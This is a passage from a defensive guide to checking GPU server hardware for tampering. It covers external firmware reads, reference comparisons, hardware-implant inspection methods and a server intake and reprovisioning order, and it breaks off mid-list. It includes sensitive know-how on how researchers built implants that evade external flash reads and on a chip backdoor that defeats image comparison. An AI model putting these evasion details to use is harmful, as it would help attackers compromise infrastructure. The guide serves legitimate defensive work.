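Half a megabyte of this flash lies outside these regions, so an operator who compares only the named regions would miss anything stored there.

The settings need particular care because the BMC flaw CVE-2026-65221 lets an attacker leave a start-up script in them. A hash can't show whether they are clean, so someone has to open the file system and look for scripts, accounts and keys that the operator didn't create.

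The host's boot flash is organized differently, into volumes that hold files, which in turn hold smaller sections, according to *SoK*, a survey of UEFI security (Surve et al., 2023). Boot order and secure boot keys may have their own region, though some systems store part of this data elsewhere. The same chip can also hold firmware for a network port and for Intel's management engine, a small processor in the chipset. The operator should compare the boot firmware file by file, so that a changed boot setting doesn't make the whole image look suspicious.

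### Choosing how to read, what to compare and how many chips

#### Clip or removal

| Method | When it works | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming header on the board | The manufacturer fitted one | Reliable contact, no soldering | Many boards have none |
| Clip | The chip has exposed legs | Quick and reversible; a clip costs about $20–50 | Other parts on the board may interfere |
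| Spring-loaded probe | The chip has flat pads at its edges | No soldering | Hard to hold steady |
| Removing the chip | Any separate flash chip, including those with contacts underneath | Nothing else on the board can interfere | Heat can damage the board, and the work may void the warranty |

On expensive boards, it is better to try a clip first. *Nyon Unchained* (2024), a forensic study of e-bike computers, recommends trying non-destructive access before removing a memory chip. *On Manually Reverse Engineering Communication Protocols of Linux Based IoT Systems* (2020) notes that chips with hidden contacts may have to be removed with a soldering station.

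The BMC's flash is awkward to read in place because the BMC starts and uses the chip if the board supplies power. The flash reader therefore usually has to power the chip itself. On a server with a removable BMC module, such as the DGX B300, an engineer can read the flash on a bench, away from the motherboard.

#### Vendor image or sister server

A vendor image is the better reference because it doesn't depend on the history of any server. However, the manufacturer usually publishes an update package, whose layout can differ from that of the flash, so an examiner has to unpack both to compare them. This is often practical, since Moore extracted a complete file system from BMC firmware from 33 of 40 vendors with standard tools and no decryption keys.

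A sister server is an identical machine running the same firmware version. Its flash already has the right layout, and comparing the two servers' flash contents quickly reveals a change made to only one of them. If the same supplier altered both servers, the contents will match, so the sister server should come from a different order or distributor. The operator should also check at least one such server against the vendor's image.

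The reference doesn't always have to be exact. When Binarly (2022) examined the UEFI implant MoonBounce, it compared the altered component with a very similar one from another firmware image and found exactly three changed routines, all of which the implant used. The comparison required specialist software and an analyst who could tell an attacker's changes from ordinary differences between versions, so the method suits an investigation better than a routine check.

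Binarly's *BrokenTrust* (2026) describes a collection of 80,000 UEFI images that covers every major vendor and about 10,000 recent device models. An operator whose manufacturer won't supply a reference image could ask a company with such a collection for help. These figures are for UEFI firmware and don't show what is available for GPUs or network cards.

#### Every chip or a sample

Reading every chip makes sense for a server with specific signs of tampering, or for one server of each model to build a set of reference images. For routine checks, the BMC and host boot chips come first. If a device keeps two copies of its firmware, the operator should read both. Reading a sample of GPUs or network cards is enough only for finding a change made to the whole batch.

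### What published cases show

Most published accounts of reading firmware with external equipment come from research. In *PMFault* (2023), a study of attacks through server management hardware, researchers used a cheap CH341A reader to copy the BMC flash of a Supermicro server. The flash had five partitions, one of which contained a Linux system. The firmware was neither encrypted nor signed, so the researchers could examine it easily, and an attacker with the same access could have replaced files in it, including the program that provides the BMC's command shell.

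Tools for checking HPE's iLO controllers have also existed for years, but not all of them bypass the suspect BMC. The *ilo4_toolbox* on GitHub includes a script that copies an iLO 4's flash and compares its hash with a known good value. It makes the copy by exploiting CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in the BMC, so an implant there could in principle tamper with the copy. Amnpardaz, which discovered iLOBleed, offers an open-source tool that copies iLO firmware and checks it against a list of approved versions. Padvish, the company's antivirus brand, doesn't explain whether the tool bypasses the BMC.

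None of the three best-known UEFI implants was discovered through an external read. ESET found LoJax with a scanner that runs on the host. Securelist reports that Kaspersky learned of MoonBounce in late 2021 from the logs of its own firmware scanner, and further analysis showed that the attackers had changed one component of the image. The same scanner caught MosaicRegressor, in which attackers had added several modules to the firmware. A copy of the flash often doesn't show how an implant got onto the chip. According to Kaspersky's *Control, Alt, Can't Delete*, investigators couldn't determine how the attackers had overwritten the original firmware.

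These cases are good evidence for scanning from the host. They provide little evidence about implants that hide from such scanners, because a scanner would not have found those. The argument for external reading therefore depends mainly on demonstrations like Smite'em. There appears to be no published case of an external read exposing an implant in an AI server.

### Telling a bad read from tampering

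A poor connection can produce an image full of differences that an inexperienced operator could mistake for tampering. The open-source flashrom project's *Misc notes and advice* lists inconsistent copies and inconsistent chip identification as the usual symptoms. Common causes are unconnected pins, wires longer than about 20 centimetres, a clock speed that is too high, and an unstable supply voltage. The easiest remedy is to slow the clock.

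In *flashrom not "seeing" W25Q128FV*, on the flashrom mailing list, a user attached a clip to a Supermicro server board, but flashrom detected the chip only about twice in 100 attempts. A log posted to the list showed the chip's identity as all ones, which typically means that the reader received no data. The user had written an image during one of the good connections, and the server then stopped working. An operator collecting evidence should never write to the original chip.

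Power causes subtler problems. In *Getting inconsistent reads with a Raspberry Pi*, Hobach (2017) described a laptop whose flash gave a different hash on each read. The Raspberry Pi he used as a reader apparently couldn't supply enough current for the chip and the circuits connected to it. Hobach solved this by leaving the power wire disconnected and letting the laptop power the chip. Huber (2017) warned him that powering a soldered chip externally should be a last resort, since it can damage other parts of the board.

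If the board supplies the power, the flash contents can change between two successful reads. flashrom's *In-System Programming* (2024) explains that Intel's management engine reads and writes the same flash, and that holding the board in reset may not stop it.

| What the operator sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chip identity, or all ones | Poor contact or no power | Reattach the clip and check the voltage |
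| Different bytes scattered across the image on each read | Electrical noise | Slow the clock and shorten the wires |
| Differences between reads only in one region | Another processor is using the chip | Stop that processor, or remove the chip |
| The first 16 MB repeated in a larger image | The reader isn't using long enough addresses | Correct the chip setting and read again |
| The same difference on every read, in a region that should be fixed | Another firmware version, or tampering | Confirm with a second reader, then identify the changed files |

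Matching hashes don't prove that a read is good, because a disconnected data wire can return the same wrong value every time. The operator should also check that the image contains recognisable structures, such as a boot loader and readable text. If a stable difference remains, an extra driver or an altered routine that jumps to new code is much stronger evidence of tampering than a changed date or serial number.

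### Time for one server and for 100

The example below is for an eight-GPU server. The chip counts and most of the sizes are assumptions, which the operator should replace with the manufacturer's figures. The example bases the host's boot flash on SentinelOne's *Moving From Common-Sense Knowledge About UEFI To Actually Dumping UEFI Firmware*, which gives 16 MB as typical and says modern systems usually have two chips.

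| Component | Chips | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | 2 | 64 MB | 128 MB |
| Host boot firmware | 2 | 16 MB | 32 MB |
| HMC | 2 | 64 MB | 128 MB |
| GPUs | 8 | 16 MB | 128 MB |
| NVLink switches | 4 | 16 MB | 64 MB |
| Network cards | 10 | 32 MB | 320 MB |
| FPGA and PCIe switch on the GPU baseboard | 2 | 32 MB | 64 MB |
| **Total** | **30** | | **864 MB** |

A mid-range reader takes about 42 seconds to copy 16 MB, so three reads take about 126 seconds per 16 MB. The other figures assume 15 minutes per chip for handling and comparison, plus time to open and reassemble the server, which is one hour for the first four chips or four hours for all 30.

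| | BMC and host boot chips | All 30 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Three reads | 21 minutes | 113 minutes |
| Opening and reassembly | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Handling and comparison | 60 minutes | 450 minutes |
| One server | 2.4 hours | 13.4 hours |
| 100 servers | 235 hours | 1,338 hours |

At 40 hours a week, one person would need about six weeks to read the four priority chips in 100 servers and 33 weeks to read everything. These estimates leave out soldering, failed reads and the preparation of reference images.

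A cheap reader such as the CH341A takes about four minutes per 16 MB, which would raise the smaller job from 235 hours to 400. For the full job, a faster reader would save little because most of the time is spent on handling. Reading at the fastest published speed, about four seconds per 16 MB, would cut only 1.7 hours from the 13.4 hours, and a clip may not work reliably at that speed.

Most operators would therefore read the four priority chips on a sample of servers and do the full job only on a suspect machine. Flash readers are cheap enough that one person could run several at once.

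### What external reading misses

Some controllers store firmware inside their own package, where a clip can't reach it. In the server above, these probably include most of the external roots of trust, the CPLDs and the power supply controllers. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) shows how hard it can be to recover such code. The researchers photographed a chip's memory cells with an electron microscope, merged 96 images and converted them into an error-free copy of the firmware. This process destroys the chip, and the chip in the study was much simpler than a modern server processor.

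Encryption can also prevent a direct comparison. If each device encrypts its flash with its own key, two clean devices will have different contents. The Black Hat slides *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021) describe how the BMC decrypts newer iLO 5 update files before writing them to flash, so a copy of the flash can't be compared directly with the file HPE distributes. The operator needs a sister server, a decrypted image from HPE or a signed measurement.

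SSDs keep much of their firmware in the same NAND flash as the user's data, in a layout that only the controller's designers fully know. Some drives have a small separate flash chip, but reading it recovers only part of the start-up code. The DPU's soldered storage is also a poor fit for this method. Replacing the drives and reinstalling the DPU is easier.

Many manufacturers publish neither flash images nor hashes for each region. Their published attestation values may help, but only if the operator knows which bytes each hash covers. Without a reference, the operator can only compare servers with one another.

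The flash chip could itself be a malicious device that returns clean data to an external reader and altered data to the server's processor. No public case of this is known, but *EM-Fault It Yourself* (2022) describes replacing a motherboard's soldered flash with an emulator to change its contents quickly. For a high-risk server, the operator can replace the chip with a new one from ordinary stock, programmed from the reference image. Comparing the external copy with a signed measurement taken while the server was running might also reveal the difference.

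Flash reads don't cover the boot disk either. *UEFI bootkits* (2026) describes implants on the EFI system partition, the small area of the disk that holds the boot loader. These implants can survive an operating system reinstall that doesn't erase the partition, so the operator has to examine or wipe it separately.

Binarly reports that 98% of the UEFI firmware released in 2025 contained at least one high-severity vulnerability, so even if the dump exactly matches the reference image, the operator has to check the version against current advisories.

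## Inspecting boards for added or altered parts

A part soldered onto the board can change data as the BMC reads it from the flash chip, so the BMC runs altered firmware even though the chip's contents match the reference image. Neither an external reader nor a version check would show this, so someone has to examine the board itself.

### The dispute over Supermicro's motherboards

The best-known and most disputed report of added parts is an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story, which said that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server motherboards during manufacture in China. *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) lists Apple and American military and intelligence agencies among the alleged targets. According to AIwire's *Bloomberg* (2018), Amazon was allegedly the first to find the chips, in 2015, while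 considering buying the startup Elemental Technologies.

*Modchips of the State*, a 2018 conference talk by the firmware developer Trammell Hudson, quotes the main claims of Bloomberg's story. According to the story, the chips connected to the BMC, looked like an ordinary small component and had reached almost 30 companies. In one case, it said, they were thin enough to fit between the layers of the board. Bloomberg said 17 people had confirmed parts of the story, but named none of them.

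The companies denied the story in unusually direct terms. Amazon's security chief wrote that the company had never found altered hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said "This did not happen." The US Director of National Intelligence said he had seen no evidence for the story, and Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) lists the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who denied it. MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018) reports that Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, also asked for a retraction and pointed out that Bloomberg had not produced an affected board. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had examined a variety of its motherboards and found no malicious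 parts (Fleishman, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*, 2018).

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, it claimed that the US government had kept Supermicro servers off classified networks but left many others in place to avoid alerting the Chinese side. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the National Security Agency (NSA) as saying it could not confirm the incident.

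No affected board has ever appeared in public. A single one would have settled the question, but the people who claimed to have seen one never produced it. Schneier on Security argues that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph would have surfaced, and that attackers have easier ways to add a backdoor. The companies' denials are not conclusive either, since the companies had a commercial interest and an audit of selected boards cannot rule out tampering on the rest. The story is unproven, and mass tampering at the factory looks unlikely. The signature flaws described earlier are a much better documented reason to check a Supermicro BMC.

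### What researchers have built

Bloomberg's pictures of the alleged implant gave engineers a specific claim to test. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* describes a six-pin chip, measuring about 1 by 2 millimetres, on unused pads between the BMC and a flash chip that probably held its firmware. The picture was an artist's impression, but Hudson says he would have put an implant exactly there.

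Hudson built an implant from a programmable chip that replaced a small resistor on the line carrying data from the flash chip to the BMC. It had no power or ground connection and drew its power from the signal. It could only change ones to zeros, but erased flash reads as all ones, so it could insert data into the empty part of the BMC's settings area as the BMC read it. The BMC then ran a script that was not stored on the flash chip.

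The script only printed a message. The physical implant worked about once in 80 attempts, an emulated version worked about half the time, and the chip was slightly larger than the resistor it would have had to imitate. Hudson regards these as ordinary engineering problems. He needed little more than the flash chip's public data sheet, which answers one of Liang's arguments, that an outsider could not communicate with the BMC without complete knowledge of Supermicro's secret designs. He did not show that the method was reliable, that it could control the host or that anyone had used it.

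For an operator, the most important part of his work is how hard the implant is to detect. It leaves the flash chip's contents unchanged, and it does not react to an external reader, because the reader requests data in a different pattern from a BMC that is starting up. Replacing the flash chip would not necessarily help. Secure boot that covers only the BMC's program might also miss the change, because the implant altered the settings.

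He also found an easier target, a server board from another large manufacturer with a serial connection that gave administrator access to the BMC without a password. A chip attached there would not need the difficult timing.

In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that one person with a board in hand could carry out such an attack without a state's resources. Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware* reports that he used a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and a $2 microchip. He soldered the chip to the motherboard of a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall, where it could reach the serial port and start its attack when the firewall booted. According to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019), the chip measured 5 by 5 millimetres, more than ten times the area of the one in Bloomberg's pictures. His experiment doesn't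 show whether someone could alter boards at a factory or get a part past a careful inspection.

Hudson notes that the NSA catalogue listing the hard-drive implant also has two entries for added hardware. GODSURGE is a part for Dell servers that connects to the processor's debug port, and FIREWALK is a small computer inside an Ethernet jack.

Hudson thinks intercepting a shipment suits this kind of attack better than subverting a factory. Extra wiring should show up when the factory scans each bare layer against the design, and a chip between layers would change the results of the electrical test. A factory also rarely knows which customer will receive a board, so altered boards would reach people who might notice. An intercepted server should differ from its sister servers, though, so comparing their boards can reveal the alteration.

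### What each inspection method can see

| Method | What it can show | What it is likely to miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by eye or camera | Extra, missing or different parts on the surface | Parts under heatsinks or inside other packages | Photographs of a trusted board |
| X-ray or computed tomography (CT) | Parts between layers; a chip in a resistor's package | A counterfeit chip built much like the real one | A machine that can take the board, and a reference |
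| Electrical impedance | Parts connected to the board's power lines | Parts powered by a signal line; power lines nobody measured | Several genuine boards |
| Power and emissions | Changes in what a chip does during a test | Functions the test does not trigger | Recordings from genuine devices |
| Imaging inside a chip | Added or replaced logic | Logic cells that look identical | The chip's design files; the method destroys the chip |

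#### By eye or camera

Factories use cameras to compare boards with their design files. An operator rarely has those files and usually has to compare the board with another one. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, a review from June 2026, describes automatic optical inspection as a way to find surface flaws. It also warns that someone could make a circuit age faster by changing the thickness or width of a copper trace, and that inspection might not reveal the change.

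Current research on automated inspection mostly concerns manufacturing faults. *PCB-MC*, a dataset published in September 2026, contains 615 images of 197 types of board and marks more than 9,400 places where a component is missing. Software trained on it has to infer from bare pads and printed outlines that a part should be there, whereas an operator checking for added parts has to notice a part on pads that should be empty. A good score on missing parts would therefore not show how often the software catches added ones. The dataset also has only about three images per type of board, so it contains few examples of normal variation.

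Image quality also limits detection. According to *ESRPCB* (2025), a study of tiny board defects, detection depends partly on the camera, the lighting and the position of the board, and low resolution and noise make it hard to tell a defect from an artefact. An operator should therefore photograph every server with the same camera, lighting and angles.

In the most relevant test of human inspection, a client commissioned Sophia D'Antoine of River Loop Security to take apart one Supermicro board after the Bloomberg article. She found places where the printed markings did not match the installed parts, and at least one component on a test pad. The test ended in a false alarm when an X-ray showed that the component was an inductor, an ordinary part with no circuitry of its own.

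#### X-ray and CT

An ordinary X-ray produces an image through the whole board, while CT combines many X-rays into cross-sections. Either should reveal a chip hidden between the board's layers. Both can also distinguish a chip from the resistor or capacitor it imitates, because the structures inside the packages look different. Hudson doubts that an X-ray would expose every counterfeit, such as a fake serial-port chip with the same package and markings as the real one but different circuitry.

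D'Antoine's case shows that an X-ray can clear a suspicious part. It involved only one part on one board, however, so it does not show how often an examiner would find a hidden chip without knowing where to look. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, estimate that X-ray, CT or destructive analysis takes hours to days per part. X-rays are therefore better suited to investigating a specific suspicion than to routine checks.

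#### Electrical impedance

Every part connected to a board's power lines slightly changes their impedance, which is their resistance to current at each frequency. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, used this to look for added parts on boards with the power off:

1. They connected probes to several points on the power lines and measured impedance from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz.
2. They calculated how much the resulting curves differed between genuine boards.
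3. They set a limit from those differences, such as the average plus three standard deviations.
4. They treated a board as suspect if its curves differed from the genuine ones by more than that limit.

In one test, the team made ten Arduino Due boards, which are small hobbyist computers. Five were genuine and five had three added circuits each. The method flagged all five altered boards and none of the genuine ones. It also made no errors on four copies of a simpler board the team had designed.

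The samples are too small for an operator to rely on those percentages. A method that catches only 55% of altered boards would still catch five out of five about one time in 20. The study's boards, with two to six layers and at most hundreds of parts, were also much simpler than a server's.

An implant like Hudson's is harder to detect this way. Zhu and colleagues explain that added chips usually connect to the power lines because they need power. Hudson's did not connect to them, so it might change the measurement very little. Voltage regulators also separate the power lines into sections when the board is off, so the examiner has to measure each section. One of the team's small development boards had more than 15 sections.

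*Parasitic Circus* (2024) tries to remove the need for a trusted board by comparing measurements with a computer simulation of the design. The researchers measured one board in six versions, with between zero and nine capacitors, and compared each measurement with simulations of all six. Five measurements matched the correct simulation best. The exception was the version with seven capacitors, which was closer to the five-capacitor simulation (a distance of 60) than to its own (170).

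No single distance limit would have separated correct boards from altered ones in that test, because correct pairs had distances of 21 to 212 and some wrong pairs had distances as low as 33. Simulation also depends on small electrical properties of each part, which even the parts' suppliers may not know exactly.

#### Power and emissions

A chip's power use changes with the instructions it runs. Thummala and colleagues recorded the power use of a small microcontroller while it encrypted data, and trained a model on 1,600 recordings of its normal firmware. They tested it on 2,000 recordings of firmware with four malicious changes. The model flagged 93.2% of these at a setting that raised false alarms on 1% of normal recordings, and 97.1% at a setting that raised them on 5%.

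They also tested each change separately:

| Change to the firmware | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra code that a particular input triggers | 100% | 100% |
| Added delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One altered bit in each encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0% |

The model missed the hidden command because the test never used it. An attacker who guesses what the test runs could keep an implant inactive during the test.

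The paper reports the result as a share of devices, but all the recordings came from one chip in one session. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested other devices or sessions. They also changed only the firmware, so the study is weak evidence about finding an extra chip on a board.

Even with a 1% false alarm rate, an operator who tested 30 small controllers in each of 100 servers could expect about 30 false alarms to investigate. Each kind of controller would also need its own model, and a firmware update could make that model obsolete.

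Radio emissions can reveal similar changes without a connection to the power line. Thummala and colleagues chose power measurements because emissions depend more on probe position and nearby electrical noise. Both methods would be difficult in a running GPU server, where the GPUs' changing power use could easily hide the power drawn by a tiny added chip.

#### Inside the chips

A board can have the right parts in the right places and still contain an altered chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in May 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well an electron microscope could find such changes in chips made in four process sizes. Smaller sizes fit more logic into the same area.

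Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team made ten changes to each chip's design files because it could not alter the finished chips. A second team, which did not know where the changes were, removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and compared it with the altered design.

| Process size | Cells compared | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
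|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Debris or dust affected 161 cells. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

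In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with better software that compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. They found every change, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same despite doing opposite things, including five pairs at 28 nanometres.

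Researchers used pairs of cells that are hard to tell apart in images to design a backdoor in a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version made its privilege check always succeed, so any program could run with full rights. They did not manufacture the chip, and more expensive imaging might tell some of the cells apart. Even so, a comparison that finds no differences does not rule out a carefully chosen change.

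Few server buyers could use this method, because it destroys the chip and needs the manufacturer's design files. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, and a large GPU covers about 800. At the same pace, one microscope would need roughly 30,000 hours, without allowing for the GPU's finer features. Buyers have to rely on the chip's manufacturer for this kind of assurance.

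### Why a GPU server is harder to inspect

The boards in these studies were mostly small and easy to reach. On an eight-GPU server, heatsinks or liquid-cooled plates cover the GPUs and much of the GPU baseboard, and their metal interferes with X-ray imaging. Removing the heatsinks or plates means replacing the thermal material and, on a liquid-cooled server, opening the cooling loop. This can damage expensive parts or void the warranty, so the operator should get the manufacturer's written agreement first.

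Two genuine boards of the same model may have different capacitors, and one may have a chip where the other has bare pads. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* explains that changing the list of fitted parts is cheaper than designing a new board for each product. Designers therefore leave pads for optional parts, larger memory chips and components from a second supplier. Zhu and colleagues advise including this variation in the reference measurements, which means finding a genuine board for each approved list of parts.

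A trusted board for comparison is the hardest thing to obtain, because even one supplied by the manufacturer would travel through much the same supply chain as the servers. As with flash contents, the operator can instead compare servers from different orders and distributors, but a match would not rule out a change made to every board at the factory.

Most operators should therefore inspect only a few places. Judging by the demonstrations, these are the area between the BMC and its flash chip, the serial and debug connections, the host's boot flash and the network jacks. A removable BMC module, like the one in the DGX B300, is a good place to start because it is small and comes out without disturbing the GPUs. An operator could buy a spare from another distributor for comparison, photograph both sides of each module and X-ray the two together.

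The rest of the server is worth photographing whenever it is already open, such as during installation or a GPU replacement. Operators can also use the pictures to check later whether a repair technician added anything.

### What to do about an unexplained difference

Most differences will have an innocent explanation, as D'Antoine's did. An operator who treats each one as an attack will soon stop looking, but ignoring one near the BMC could mean missing the only visible sign of an implant. The operator can work through a difference like this:

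1. Remove power and keep the server off the cluster. Leave the part in place, and photograph it with the board's revision and serial number.
2. Look for the same part on other servers from that order and from a different one. If every board in a batch has it, a change of supplier is the likeliest cause. If only one board has it, look for a repair record.
3. Ask the manufacturer whether the part is on an approved list for that exact revision. The answer should be in writing and give a part number.
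4. Find out what the part connects to. A part on a flash data line or a debug port is more worrying than an extra capacitor beside a fan connector.
5. X-ray the part and an undisputed example of what it appears to be. A silicon chip inside what should be a resistor is strong evidence of tampering.
6. If the part is still unexplained, replace the board and send the original to a specialist laboratory. Do not desolder the part and put the board back into service, because that destroys evidence and there may be a second implant.

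If the laboratory confirms an implant, the operator should inspect every server from the same shipment. The operator also needs to recheck the removed server's network cards, drives and GPU baseboard before reusing them, because an implant attached to the BMC could have altered their firmware.

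## Accepting, reprovisioning and retiring servers

Checks done in the wrong order can undo one another. The same sequence works for new servers, servers that change users and parts that return from repair, although the details differ.

### The working order

| Step | What the operator does | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | Connects the BMC to a test network with nothing else on it | A compromised server could attack others as soon as it has power and a network |
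| 2. Inventory | Compares the parts with the order, and counts them inside the chassis | A missing attestation report goes unnoticed unless the operator knows which devices should answer |
| 3. First attestation | Collects signed measurements, and copies the flash on sampled servers | Reflashing destroys the evidence of how the server arrived |
| 4. Reflash | Forces new firmware from offline media, starting with the BMC | The BMC delivers many of the other updates and could tamper with them |
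| 5. Cold power cycle | Removes all power, then reimages the host | Some chips run their old code until standby power is gone, and could interfere with the new system |
| 6. Fresh measurements | Repeats the attestation | Many devices hash their firmware only at start-up, so earlier results describe the old firmware |
| 7. Management settings | Sets final passwords, accounts and network access | The factory reset that accompanies step 4 would erase them |
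| 8. Admission | Issues certificates and connects the server to the cluster | An earlier certificate would vouch for an unchecked device |

Step 4 needs offline media because recovery copies inside the server may be old or altered. NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes restoring a BlueField-3 from "golden images" that the card's own BMC stores. If that BMC is compromised, the images can't be trusted either.

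The host's measurements are not very reliable unless the BMC is also clean. NSA and CISA published joint guidance on BMCs in June 2023. In its summary, NSA (2023) warns that an attacker can use a BMC to disable the TPM and secure boot, and to spread implants across a network. The agencies' recommendations on passwords, updates, monitoring and network separation match the BMC checks described earlier.

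The operator sometimes needs to set a password before step 7. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2024-35124* (2024) describes a BMC that was vulnerable from the moment it joined a network until someone set its admin password. The operator should therefore set a temporary password over a direct cable in step 1, and another right after the factory reset. If several new servers are in quarantine together, each needs its own network segment.

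Another mistake is to use a server's own measurements as the reference. NVIDIA Infra Controller, software for managing fleets of GPU servers, has a command that approves all waiting machines by their boot measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Ingesting Hosts*. If nobody has compared those measurements with the manufacturer's values, the command could approve an altered server.

### A new server

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends that buyers require secure boot, a TPM and a platform certificate in the purchase contract. Buyers have to specify the TPM because it is typically an add-on for servers. The platform certificate is a signed document that ties a server to its manufacturer, model and serial number and lists its internal parts. A reseller that changes the hardware should add a second certificate that records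 the change.

On delivery, the receiving department checks the certificate's signature and compares the listed components with those in the machine, preferably on an isolated network. NIST (2022) demonstrated this for laptops and servers with commercial and open-source tools.

A platform certificate lists a server's components, so it can expose counterfeit and swapped parts. However, a genuine network card with altered firmware would still match the list, as would a board with an added chip that does not report its identity. The operator should also ask whether the list includes the GPUs, network cards and DPUs.

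NVIDIA's software automates much of this intake. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, the software collects the inventory through the BMCs, compares each machine with the expected configuration, and quarantines any server whose firmware it can't bring up to the site's baseline. Attestation is off by default, so an operator should turn it on before the first server arrives. The operator should still count the parts by hand, because the inventory depends on the BMC being tested.

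### A server that changes users

#### Cloudborne

In February 2019, Eclypsium published a test of IBM's SoftLayer cloud, which rented whole physical servers to one customer at a time. The company called the weakness Cloudborne. The test had three steps:

1. The researchers rented a Supermicro server, confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware, and recorded its serial numbers.
2. They changed one bit in a comment in one of the BMC's text files, installed the altered firmware and added an administrator account.
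3. They returned the server, then rented others until they got the same one back.

IBM's cleaning process removed the extra account but left the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its root password in place. A version check would presumably have passed, because the researchers had changed only a comment in the latest firmware release.

The test made a harmless change to one server, in a data centre that seemed to have few machines of that type. Even so, it is strong evidence that IBM had not reflashed that BMC between customers. It doesn't show that anyone exploited this, and IBM said it had found no sign that anyone had.

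Eclypsium had reported the problem in September 2018, and IBM responded publicly the day before the research came out. In a statement quoted by The Register (2019), IBM promised to reflash every BMC with factory firmware before the next customer received the server, "including those that are already reporting up-to-date firmware". IBM would also erase the logs and regenerate the passwords. Reflashing BMCs that look up to date is the essential change, since the altered server's BMC was one of them.

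IBM rated the severity low, while Eclypsium put it at 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media, IBM argued that BMCs have little processing power and memory, and that each customer's BMCs are on a private network. Private networks would make it harder to attack other customers' BMCs, but would not protect the next customer to rent the altered server. Limited processing power is also weak reassurance, because iLOBleed ran on a BMC and was still able to wipe the server's disks.

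IBM's remedy covers only BMCs, not drives, network cards or the host's boot firmware. If the reflash runs through the suspect BMC, an implant there could fake it.

#### What cloud companies now say they do

Amazon concentrates on preventing firmware changes. On a bare-metal server, its Nitro security chip stops the main processors from updating firmware, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. At each start, a separate controller checks the boot firmware, the BMC and "all other system firmware" before the host's processors or the BMC can run. AWS doesn't specify whether that includes the GPU baseboard's firmware. These checks contribute to a wait of 20 minutes or more before a new bare-metal server is reachable, according to AWS.

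Oracle's *Secure Compute* describes a dedicated hardware component that Oracle uses to wipe and reinstall server firmware between customers, on every type of server they rent. Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* adds that the component triggers a power cycle and confirms that the installation finished. In a blog post, Oracle claims that this covers "all firmware" and mentions malware in drives as well as in boot firmware. It isn't clear whether the power cycle also removes standby power.

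These are the companies' own accounts, and a customer can't easily verify them. A customer who checks the hardware directly may have to repeat the checks after a restart. Oracle's *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances* warns that a server stopped for more than 48 hours restarts on different hardware.

Smaller cloud companies may rely on NVIDIA's tools. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* advises them to put the firmware of every device in a known good state between customers, and to attest BMCs, DPUs and hosts. NVIDIA Infra Controller does less by default. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes an automatic process that erases the drives, resets the InfiniBand devices and checks the memory-overwrite setting. Operators also verify that host and DPU firmware match the site's default version.

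In NVIDIA's process, operators reinstall the firmware and remove mains power manually, and only if site policy requires it. Altered firmware that reports the right version could therefore go undetected, as it would have in the Cloudborne test. Turning on attestation would help, but in this software it relies on the host's TPM, which doesn't normally measure the BMC's firmware.

#### Changes to the working order

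For a used server, the operator should assume that the previous user had administrator rights on the host. The working order then needs these additions:

- During quarantine, keep the old operating system from starting, and copy the BMC's logs to another machine before erasing them.
- During the reflash, replace or purge the drives and reinstall the DPU, whatever versions they report.
- After the cold power cycle, clear the TPM and the host's boot variables before taking fresh measurements.
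- When entering the management settings, replace every password that the previous user could have seen.

Deleting a server's record too early can skip cleanup. NVIDIA's *Force deleting and rebuilding NICo hosts* warns that a forced deletion bypasses it and may leave the former customer's operating system running.

### Parts that leave or come back

A part sent for repair may carry out passwords, keys or training data. Before it goes, the operator should:

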